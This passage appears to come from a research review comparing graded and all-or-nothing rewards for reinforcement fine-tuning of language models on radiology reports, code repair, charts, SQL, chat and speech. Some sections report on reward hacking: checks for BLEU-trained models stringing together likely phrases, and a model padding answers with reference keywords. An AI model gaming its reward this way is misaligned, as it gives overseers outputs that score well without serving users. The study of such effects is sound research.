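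The weights in such a mixture may not reflect each metric's influence on training, because the component whose scores vary more within a group dominates the advantages. Suppose four reports have clinical scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and BLEU scores of 0.12, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.14. With equal weights, the advantages are 0.96, 1.04, −1.04 and −0.96, so the clinical score determines the sign of each advantage and BLEU changes its size only slightly. If all four clinical scores were equal, the advantages would depend only on BLEU and would be −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. BLEU therefore matters mainly in groups where the clinical metric doesn't separate the reports.

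Guo and colleagues count uncertain findings as absent, while *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* counts them as positive during training and evaluation. Counting them as positive means that a cautious word no longer changes the score sharply, but the reward also stops distinguishing a suspicion from a firm diagnosis.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) makes a clinical metric less coarse by averaging three versions of RadGraph F1. The simplest gives credit for each matching entity, the second also checks whether the entity has any relation to others, and the strictest requires the type and target of each relation to match. A report that names the right finding but links it to the wrong part of the body can therefore earn partial credit. The paper also uses three other rewards, including a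 CheXbert F1 that gives extra weight to rare findings. Without that weighting, a policy could score well by describing only common findings.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OraPO*, score a report by the clinical facts it contains. They argue that BLEU and similar rewards penalise factual errors too lightly. When every sampled report in a group fails, the model learns nothing from plain GRPO, so their method switches to preference learning, which trains the model to favour a better report over its own failed one.

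*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RadCliQ, a metric designed to agree with radiologists, as a weighted combination of RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity, BERTScore and BLEU, so it still partly measures word overlap. GREEN instead uses a language model to list the matched findings and clinically significant errors in a report. It could penalise an effusion reported on the wrong side, which CheXpert F1 would miss, but using it as a reward requires running a language model on every sampled report.

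These set-ups differ from Guo and colleagues' failed runs in several ways. Most combine a clinical score with other scores that break its ties, and some also change the algorithm or the treatment of uncertain findings. Those that use CheXbert rely on a different labelling program, which matters if misread phrases caused the collapse. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat Guo and colleagues' CheXpert F1 run, changing one setting at a time and starting with the KL coefficient.

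## All-or-nothing and graded rewards compared on code and visual tasks

The runs in Guo and colleagues' X-ray experiments may have differed in more than the reward. Studies of software repair and visual reasoning offer cleaner comparisons because each trained the same model in the same way and changed only how strictly outputs were scored. Graded rewards did better in most of these studies, though by much less than in the film-quotation experiment, and yes-or-no rewards did better in one.

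### Software repair with similar or identical text

SWE-RL, a training method from February 2025, taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix reported problems in real software. The model writes a patch (a set of code changes), and the reward is the sequence similarity, from 0 to 1, between this patch and the one a human developer wrote. A variant of the method rewarded only an exact match with the human patch.

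| Reward | Correct format | Problems repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Text similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The exact-match reward still averaged about zero at the end of training, about 1,600 steps in. Developers can fix the same problem in many ways, so the model almost never reproduced the human patch exactly. Both runs used the required format about equally often, so formatting can't explain much of the gap in repairs.

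The repair rates come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from GitHub, where a patch succeeds only if the repaired program passes the project's tests. Neither reward involved running code, so text similarity was a proxy for passing tests, and the improvement carried over to the test results.

The gap of 5.8 points is 29 problems. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. Both models attempted the same problems, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the standard error doesn't measure how much the gap would vary if the training were repeated.

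Text similarity can also reward the wrong patch. Suppose the human fix contains the line `if n > 0:`. Python's standard sequence similarity gives these scores to two alternatives:

| Line | Effect | Similarity | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if n >= 0:` | wrong when n is 0 | 0.947 | 0 |
| `if 0 < n:` | same as the human fix | 0.556 | 0 |

This is the same reward inversion that BLEU produced for the pleural effusion. SWE-RL acknowledges that its reward may discourage patches that work as well as the human one but look different. The reward probably helped anyway because many of the model's bad patches change the wrong part of the file and so share little text with the human fix.

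Running the tests during training would avoid the inversion, but it requires good tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) develops a model to score patches without running them, and gives two reasons: the need for high-quality tests limits the data available for training, and unreliable tests give unreliable rewards.

### Software repair with similar text or similar meaning

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two graded rewards for the same kind of task. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model and sampled eight patches per problem. One reward measured how similar each patch's text was to the human patch. The other used the language model Kimi-Dev-72B to score how similar the two patches were in meaning. They also tried a version of each reward that set scores below 0.5 to zero.

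The models had four attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The prompt contained the files that needed fixing in one test and four files selected by a search in the other.

| Reward | Correct files: average | Correct files: solved at least once | Retrieved files: average | Retrieved files: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
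| Text similarity | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Text similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Similarity of meaning | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Similarity of meaning, zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

Similarity of meaning outperformed similarity of text by an average of only 0.4 points with the correct files and 1.1 with retrieved files. Setting low text scores to zero improved results on all four measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity is unreliable below 0.5, while the meaning score remains useful even when the code looks quite different.

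That explanation is plausible, because two patches that share little text with the human fix may differ mainly in irrelevant ways, but the evidence for it is thin. Zeroing the low text scores raised the average repair rates by 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one or two problems out of 500. In a separate test with the meaning reward, changing the maximum length of the training prompts varied the average repair rate with the correct files from 42.8% to 44.1%, a wider range than the four rewards produced.

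The cut-off also makes the reward sparser. For example, four patches with text scores of 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 have advantages of 1.50, 0.12, −0.35 and −1.27. With the cut-off, the scores become 0.60, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If the best patch had scored 0.49, all four would have tied at 0. Even so, losing some of the grading did no visible harm to a model that could already fix about 40% of the problems, and may have helped it slightly.

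### Drawing on charts with a hit-or-miss reward

In visual reasoning, a graded reward can directly measure the distance from the right answer. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to use simple tools to zoom in, rotate or flip an image, draw a line, or mark a point. For example, the model can mark each point in part of a chart before counting them.

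Training had two stages of 200 steps each. The first rewarded correct use of the tools, and the second rewarded only the final answer. For the drawing tools, the researchers compared two rewards in the first stage. The hit-or-miss reward gave 1 if a mark landed within 10 pixels of the right place and 0 otherwise. The graded reward was

score = max(0, 1 − d / T)

where d is the distance from the right place in pixels and T is a tolerance. For a point on an image of width W and height H,

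T = √((W/4)² + (H/4)²)

On a chart of 512 by 512 pixels, T is 181. A mark 40 pixels from the target scores 0.78 with the graded reward and 0 with the all-or-nothing reward. The area within 10 pixels of the target covers only 0.12% of the chart, so even 16 random marks would have a 2% chance of including a hit. If the target is near the centre, about 39% of the chart earns some graded credit. A trained model doesn't mark points at random, but these figures show how much easier it is to start learning with the graded reward.

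| Measure | Hit-or-miss | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Point-marking calls per sample | 0.23 | 0.643 |
| All tool calls per sample, ChartQA-Pro | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| Accuracy, ChartQA-Pro | 37.9% | 39.1% |

The model used the point tool almost three times as often with the graded reward, but its accuracy on ChartQA-Pro, a benchmark of questions about charts, rose by only 1.2 points. Dong and colleagues report 38.8% elsewhere for what appears to be the same graded setting. On a benchmark of rotated documents, their full method scores 77.3% in one table and 79.4% in another, so the 1.2-point gain on ChartQA-Pro could be chance.

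The graded reward clearly taught the model to use the tool more, but this experiment gives little evidence that the extra marks led to better answers. Only 6.2% of the fully trained model's tool calls on chart benchmarks marked points, while 82.8% zoomed in.

The timing of tool training may have mattered more than how finely the reward was graded. Rewarding tool use and answers in a single stage gave 58.1% on the rotated documents, below the 62.6% from rewarding answers alone and far below the 77.3% from the two-stage method. In the single-stage training, the model often went back to reasoning in text without the tools.

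### Yes-or-no judgements that beat continuous scores

Shu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in SAIL-RL. When a second model checked the reasoning of their eight-billion-parameter model, yes-or-no judgements worked better than continuous scores between 0 and 1:

| Benchmark | Yes-or-no | Continuous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 49.6 | 47.5 | 2.1 |
| LogicVista | 63.8 | 59.4 | 4.4 |
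| MMMU | 66.1 | 62.8 | 3.3 |

MathVision tests maths with images, LogicVista tests visual logic, and MMMU covers questions from many academic subjects.

Shu and colleagues argue that a judge can't reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, so its fine-grained scores contain arbitrary differences that add noise to the advantages and make training less stable. Dividing by the spread of the scores can magnify these differences, as it does with near-identical BLEU scores. If the judge instead answered yes to every question for a whole group of equally good answers, the answers would tie and their advantages would all be zero.

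A comparison with another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they rewarded only the answer, the model scored 47.3 on MathVision and 61.4 on LogicVista. With the judge's continuous scores, it reached 47.5 and 59.4, so those scores barely helped on MathVision and seem to have hurt on LogicVista. The judge's ratings were useful only in yes-or-no form. But Shu and colleagues did not report how much the judge's scores changed when it rated the same reasoning twice, which would have tested the explanation directly.

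This result is weaker evidence for all-or-nothing rewards than it first appears, because the better reward was still graded. It averages three yes-or-no judgements, so the reasoning behind a correct answer can score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and these steps are large enough for the judge to apply consistently. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar compromise for database queries, in which a judge chooses one of six grades from "Very Bad" to "Excellent".

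### Database queries and the case for a simple reward

Researchers disagree most openly about graded rewards in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into an SQL database query. The usual metric is execution accuracy, under which the model's query is correct if it returns the same result as a reference query.

*Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how coarse this metric is with an example. A user asks how many female students are enrolled, and the database records their sex as "F". A query that looks for "Female" but is otherwise correct earns 0, the same as a nonsensical query. A query that uses an unnecessary table but returns the right count earns 1.

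*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2026) nevertheless argues that a simple reward based on execution keeps training stable and aligned with the task, and avoids "brittle intermediate supervision". Its seven-billion-parameter model beat earlier systems of about 70 billion parameters. This shows that a simple reward can work very well, but not that partial credit would have done worse, because careful data selection and a strong supervised start also contributed.

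Even this reward isn't strictly all-or-nothing. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), which follows the same design, gives 1 for a correct result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that doesn't run. When only some queries in a group run and none is correct, GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the 0.1 has as much influence as a full reward would. This helps while the model is learning to write valid SQL, but the reward doesn't show which of the queries that run is closest to the answer.

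Other researchers give more partial credit, in several ways:

- *Reasoning-SQL* (2025) adds credit for using the right tables and columns, for sharing word sequences with the reference query, for valid syntax and for a language model's assessment. According to its ablations, these rewards did better than execution accuracy alone.
- *Reward-SQL* (2025) adds a trained model that scores each step. With everything else the same, this raised execution accuracy on BIRD, a widely used benchmark, from 59.6% to 61.8%. It also reduced the variation after the first 50 training steps from ±0.76 to ±0.58.
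- *Think2SQL* runs the query and grades its result. The paper reports that this clearly beat both a binary reward and earlier graded ones. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, lists the quantities it grades as precision, recall and cardinality (the number of rows).
- *SQL-ASTRA* compares the columns in the two results. It gained 5% on BIRD over GRPO with a binary reward, but it also changed how credit is shared across several rounds of querying, so the gain can't be attributed to the finer grading alone.

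Grading a query by its result instead of its text avoids penalising a correct query for being written differently from the reference. If the reference query returns ten rows, and the model's query returns nine of them plus three others, execution accuracy would be 0, but counted by rows, precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and recall is 9/10, or 0.90.

These comparisons favour partial credit, although each comes from a paper proposing such a reward. *Reward-SQL* also found less variation with the extra scores, so simpler rewards are not always more stable. In another of its ablations, GRPO with the outcome reward alone reached 62.6%, slightly below the 63.2% from supervised training.

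For a model that already answers around 60% of questions correctly, execution accuracy is mainly a coarse reward, although *Progress-SQL* (2026) calls it "highly sparse". The reward is also sparse on any questions the model never gets right, which an average can hide.

A reward based only on a query's result can't correct errors that don't change that result. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues simulated GRPO with queries that could contain two kinds of error. When unnecessary tables never changed the result, they remained in 20% of queries after 2,000 steps with the execution reward, while errors in the filters, which usually did change it, fell to 0.4%. When 30% of the table errors changed the result, their rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps. Adding direct checks for the errors to the reward lowered the rate to 2.1%, or 3.3% when the checks were often wrong. The simulation adjusted only two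 error probabilities and involved no language model, so the exact figures shouldn't be expected in practice.

Even when the model succeeds often enough to learn from the task metric, that metric can omit things a user may care about. Execution accuracy, for example, doesn't measure a query's speed or whether it will still work after the database changes. But a checkable reward can work well for users who want only the right result. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes a model that reached human-level accuracy through training with verifiable rewards.

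### When finer grading helps

As with the film quotation, a graded reward helps most when the model almost never succeeds by the stricter one. Dong and colleagues' results with image tools show this within a single study. The model learned to use the rotation and flipping tools heavily, even though their reward was all-or-nothing. Each altered document had undergone one of five changes, which one of five simple calls would undo. A call chosen at random from those five is right 20% of the time, so 16 attempts have a 97% chance of including a success, compared with 2% for 16 random marks on a chart.

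Training depends on how often the model's outputs earn reward. With exact match, the SWE-RL model repaired 29.0% of the test problems while its training reward stayed near zero. It could often write a working patch, but only one version of that patch would earn the reward. The repair rate alone would not have revealed this problem.

Once successes are common, a graded score has to be reliable enough to justify the noise it adds. A program computes the same pixel distance or query result every time, but a language model's score may vary. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained on scores from models that predict human preferences. With a seven-billion-parameter scorer, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 350. Changing how they averaged the loss and limiting extreme rewards moved it to step 950. When they trained a different model with a 72-billion-parameter scorer,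 training was stable without those measures or a KL penalty.

Judged scores can still work, as the meaning scores for software patches show. Comparing a patch with a human fix is probably easier than placing free-form reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. If a judge can't make fine distinctions consistently, asking it a few yes-or-no questions is better.

A reliable score must also rise as an output gets closer to the goal. A mark 20 pixels from its target is better than one 100 pixels away, but a patch that shares more text with the human fix may fail while one that shares less works. N-gram overlap has the same weakness for SQL, where a correct and an incorrect join can differ by only a few tokens.

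Shu and colleagues' experiments show that partial credit can weaken the incentive to answer correctly, even when each part of the reward is sensible. Their usual reward multiplies the scores for the answer, the reasoning and the decision whether to reason at length, so a wrong answer earns nothing. Averaging the three scores instead would give 2/3 to a wrong answer with good marks for the other two, the same as a right answer with worthless reasoning. Averaging made the reward denser but lowered the model's scores by 3.3 points on MathVision, 3.1 on LogicVista and 2.3 on MMMU.

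The zoom tool had a similar problem, and Dong and colleagues corrected it by changing the weights in its graded score. An ordinary F1 score penalises extra background as heavily as missing parts of the target. A crop that contains the whole target but is four times as large scores 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40, although it shows everything the model needs. Reducing the weight of the extra area to a tenth raises the score to 2/(2 + 0.3), or 0.87. With this change, the model zoomed in more often, and its accuracy on a visual search benchmark rose from 42.9% to 46.3%, a larger gain than the graded drawing reward brought on charts.

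## BLEU as the reward for instruction following and speech

A request such as "write a cover letter" has many good answers and no simple test for correctness. Developers therefore usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its scores for reinforcement fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues used BLEU instead, in a method called BLEUBERI. They compared it with a learned reward model, which also gives graded scores, so their results can show whether BLEU is a usable proxy but not whether it helps by being less sparse than a task metric.

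### How often BLEU agrees with people

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues tested how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one people preferred. They took about 900 comparisons, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. Other language models wrote the reference answers, but some refused some of the questions, which left 889 comparisons.

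| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section, so BLEU with five references is either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gap could easily be chance, and the larger one is less likely to be.

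Agreement of 74.2% is well above the roughly 61% implied by Chen and Cherry's translation results. One likely reason is that two chatbots can give very different answers, and some of the differences show up in the wording. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred answer had a heading for each language and the right figure, 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, while the other answer scored 0.10. A GRPO group is probably a harder test, because all its answers come from the same model. Chang and colleagues did not measure agreement within such groups.

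The length of the reference also matters. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the references and the answers they were used to score differed more in length (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched word sequences obscure the informative ones.

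BLEU's brevity penalty is another possible explanation. Against a 450-word reference, BLEU multiplies the scores of a 100-word and a 120-word answer by e^(1 − 4.5) = 0.030 and e^(1 − 3.75) = 0.064, so the longer answer scores higher unless its n-gram precision is less than about half that of the shorter one. Against a 160-word reference, the multipliers are 0.549 and 0.717, so the longer answer's is only 31% larger. With very long references, BLEU therefore ranks answers largely by length.

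On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. The same quantity can appear in different forms in correct solutions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and BLEU's usual method of splitting text into words may handle equations badly.

BLEU and the reward models also seem to make different mistakes. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score, with both put on the same scale, matched people's judgments more often than either score alone.

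### Training on the hardest prompts

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with reference answers. Most were writing tasks, which suits BLEU. People wrote 45.2% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The base model answered every prompt, and the team trained on the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

GRPO then sampled eight answers per prompt. The reward was BLEU, the score of the smaller reward model, or a random number between 0 and 1. The random reward was a useful control because earlier work had found that random rewards could improve some Qwen models at maths. These are the averages over four benchmarks of chat requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

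| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.3 points, while training with the reward model improved it by 11.6. The smaller Qwen model gained 3.7 and 6.1 points respectively. Llama could barely handle chat prompts at first, so it had one supervised pass over all 50,000 examples before the experiment. BLEU then did slightly better than the reward model, but another supervised pass over the 5,000 hard examples did better than either.

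The longer supervised runs beat BLEU on both Qwen models using the same references. Each supervised step covered 32 references, while each GRPO step covered eight answers to each of four prompts. Over 1,250 steps, supervised training went through 40,000 references, counting repeats, and GRPO went through 5,000. Chang and colleagues reasonably say that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, anyone who has the references for BLEU could also use them for ordinary supervised training, which doesn't require the model to generate answers.

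How well BLEU worked as a reward depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In runs with 1,000 prompts each, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 after random ones, 38.8 after medium ones and 33.4 after the easiest. The last result is below the model's starting average of 34.3, although Chang and colleagues write that BLEU improved on the base model in every case.

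A plausible explanation is that answers to easy prompts already resemble the reference and differ mostly in wording, and GRPO magnifies those small differences. On hard prompts, the base model may sometimes ignore the request. For example, when asked for headlines about bio-energy, it wrote about counting fruit in two baskets, with some code and Korean text. BLEU scores can easily separate such an answer from a real attempt.

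The choice of references mattered too. Models trained on 1,000 hard prompts scored 45.3 with Tulu 3's own references, 42.4 with references from Claude, and only 34.6 with references from Gemini. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so even its longest answers would usually have incurred a brevity penalty. The model trained on Gemini's references improved from 51.8 to 61.8 on one benchmark but fell from 16.2 to 10.1 on another.

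Rewards that agreed with people more often did not reliably produce better models. Training on 1,000 prompts with BLEU alone gave a score of 45.3. Combining BLEU with the reward model gave 43.9, although the combination had agreed with people more often. Using five references gave 44.2. Across five models that wrote references, the correlation between agreement with people and the trained model's score was 0.34, which is weak evidence with only five data points.

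### Checks for reward hacking

A model trained on BLEU might learn to produce likely phrases without giving good answers. Chang and colleagues checked for this in several ways, first measuring factual accuracy with VeriScore. In VeriScore, one language model extracts the factual claims from an answer and another checks each claim against web search results. The score depends on both the share of claims that the search results support and whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

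| Questions | Supervised, one pass | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

These scores suggest that training on BLEU did not make the model less truthful than the alternatives. But VeriScore checks the individual claims in an answer, not whether the answer is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka and gave a birth date that the checker rejected. The answer also got credit for the irrelevant claim that Tanaka had lived through the First World War. The checker accepted one wording of the claim that she had lived through the Great Depression and rejected another.

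After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so BLEU can hardly have rewarded it directly. The models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining. This is plausible because GRPO reinforces even a useless first word if the rest of the answer scores well.

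Finally, two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU as the reward and the other with the reward model. Both annotators had co-written the paper, but they hadn't set up the task or seen the answers before. They did not know which version had written which answer, and the researchers removed openings such as "Certainly!" that could have revealed this.

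One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 57 pairs, so if that annotator called more than six pairs a tie, they preferred the reward model's answer more often than the BLEU-trained model's. When both annotators expressed a preference, their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

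These checks make crude reward hacking unlikely, since a model that strung together matching phrases should have done badly on all of them. They can't rule out a modest loss of quality, because with 120 pairs the margin of error on each annotator's percentage is about 9 points.

### Later tests on chat requests

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried BLEU again as one of several rewards. They used 10,000 prompts chosen at random, with references by GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the results of three runs. BLEU again improved the untrained Qwen models, but it did not match the reward model:

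| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 11.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 |
| Supervised | 36.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 31.6 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 | 44.3 |

On the larger Qwen model, training with BLEU scored 5.7 points lower than training with the reward model, compared with 1.3 points lower in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The benchmarks differ, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, which may explain part of the difference, since Chang and colleagues found BLEU much less effective on random prompts than on hard ones. Jiang and colleagues also used a newer reward model. In both studies, several passes of supervised training on the same references matched or beat BLEU on the Qwen models.

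Training with BLEU as the reward made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse. Unlike the models that Chang and colleagues used, this model had already been trained extensively to follow instructions. Its largest drop, from 76.8 to 69.2, was on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as formatting rules. An answer can break such a rule and still share most of its wording with the reference, so BLEU barely penalises the mistake. But the model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, rose from 34.3 to 39.6.

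Jiang and colleagues argue that BLEU misses the content people care about. Their reward is based on whether keywords from the reference appear in the right order, along with checks of style. It raised the larger Qwen model's score to 39.8. Keyword order was essential. When they counted only the share of keywords that appeared, the smaller Qwen model padded its answers to include more of them, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. BLEU's precision scores discourage such padding.

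A less controlled comparison also favours reward models. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared the released BLEUBERI models with models trained to plan before answering, using a reward model to score the answers. The BLEU-trained Qwen model averaged 19.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.2 for its reward-model counterpart. For the Llama models, the averages were 11.6 and 24.0. The planning and the training data also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

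BLEU also takes less computation than a reward model, but this shortens training only slightly. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a fast implementation of BLEU scored an answer about 48 times faster than the smaller reward model. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, though, a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model, because most of the time went on other work, such as generating the answers. The larger saving is not having to collect human preferences and train a reward model on them.

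### Overlap rewards for speech

BLEU suits spoken question answering and speech translation better than open-ended chat because these tasks usually come with reference texts. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained IBM's Granite Speech models, which take speech as input and write text. On questions about audiobook passages, the two-billion-parameter model's BLEU score rose from 27.7 to 40.9 with supervised training and to 44.9 with GRPO and a BLEU reward. On English-to-German translation, supervised training lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's BLEU from 32.5 to 31.6, while GRPO raised it to 35.1.

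Measuring success with the training reward favours that reward, so Elmakies and colleagues also trained the smaller model on four other overlap metrics and scored every version on all of them:

| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 44.90 | 68.56 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 68.48 | 94.45 | 65.77 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 68.87 | 53.45 | 64.76 | 60.65 | 93.54 | 63.35 |
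| ROUGE-2 | 37.82 | 68.59 | 54.15 | 65.27 | 58.87 | 93.52 | 63.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 68.68 | 53.84 | 65.44 | 59.27 | 93.56 | 63.12 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 66.99 | 51.74 | 62.63 | 70.25 | 94.04 | 63.89 |

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, and the BLEU reward gave the best average. Nearly all its lead over the ROUGE rewards comes from the BLEU and METEOR scores. On the other four metrics, the BLEU-trained model averages 70.3 and the ROUGE-trained models average 70.2 to 70.4.

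All six metrics measure similarity to a reference, and neither people nor a language model judged whether the answers were correct. The experiment therefore shows that gains from training on BLEU carry over well to similar metrics, which is a weaker result than showing that the model understands speech better. *LEAF* (2026), which takes this method as its baseline, adds scores from language-model judges to the overlap metrics.

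The choice between overlap metrics may matter less for translation. In *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize*, Dong, Huang and Wang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to transcribe English speech and then translate it into four languages. They compared BLEU as a reward with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs. The chrF++ reward gave slightly better translations by both metrics on one dataset, and BLEU gave slightly better ones on the other. No difference exceeded 0.21 points. They chose chrF++ because it led to marginally fewer transcription errors.

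Their results also show that a model trained with an overlap reward on one task can get worse at a related one. When the model translated directly and only the translation was rewarded, its average BLEU on the main test set rose from 29.5 to 31.7, but its word error rate in transcription rose from 7.7% to 8.7%. The version that wrote a transcript first, and was also rewarded for the transcript's accuracy, had a word error rate of 6.5% and a BLEU score of 33.4.

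Elmakies and colleagues' speech training diverged without a KL penalty, especially on larger datasets, much as Guo and colleagues' X-ray runs collapsed. Dong, Huang and Wang also left the penalty out of their speech training, but they improved both translation and transcription in a single pass over their data.

### A small dialogue model

BLEU worked much less well as a reward for Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on ten million words of conversation between children and adults, then used proximal policy optimization to improve its replies. The reward was each reply's smoothed single-word BLEU score (BLEU-1) against one reply from a larger model playing the child.

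The reward rose during training, but the language tests mostly showed no gain or a loss:

| Test | Before | After training on BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro) | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Choosing the real reply over a random one of equal word length | 64.3 | 62.0 |
| Telling words from invented words | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Following changes to objects in a text | 30.7 | 16.2 |

Two properties of the reward likely explain this. First, a child can answer "where's the kitty?" with "all gone" or "under the bed", which share no words, so matching a single reference reply is a poor test of whether an answer makes sense. Padovani and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that a reference too far from the model's reply could push training in the wrong direction. Second, BLEU-1 ignores word order, so it gives almost no reward for better grammar.

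Rewards based on similarity of meaning, a language model's rating and the larger model's confidence didn't improve grammar either. All three raised the score for following changes to objects, though, so the sharp fall on that test was specific to BLEU-1. The runs were sometimes unstable, and Padovani and colleagues did not tune the training settings, so the settings may have contributed to the poor results.

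## How training on a proxy can lead away from the real goal

The small dialogue model's BLEU-1 reward rose as its grammar got worse, while the X-ray model produced better diagnostic labels after training on BLEU-4. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties of a reward that help explain how training on a proxy can make a model worse or better.

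Accuracy is the share of output pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the true reward. A pair counts as an error if its outputs tie under one reward but not the other. Reward variance is the variance of the proxy's scores over the outputs that the current policy generates for a prompt. It is large only if likely outputs get clearly different scores.

Suppose a policy writes four outputs equally often, and two proxies score them as follows:

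| | Worst output | Second worst | Second best | Best output | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proxy | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 6 of 6 | 0.00000125 |
| Second proxy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.157 |

In a plain policy gradient, the push on an output is proportional to how far its score is above the average. For the best output, that distance is 0.0015 under the first proxy and 0.675 under the second. The second proxy, though less accurate, therefore pushes the best output up 450 times as hard.

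Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward is. If V is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). Dividing V by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The 2023 theorem on vanishing gradients showed only that the gradient starts small, while the new proof shows that it also can't grow quickly.

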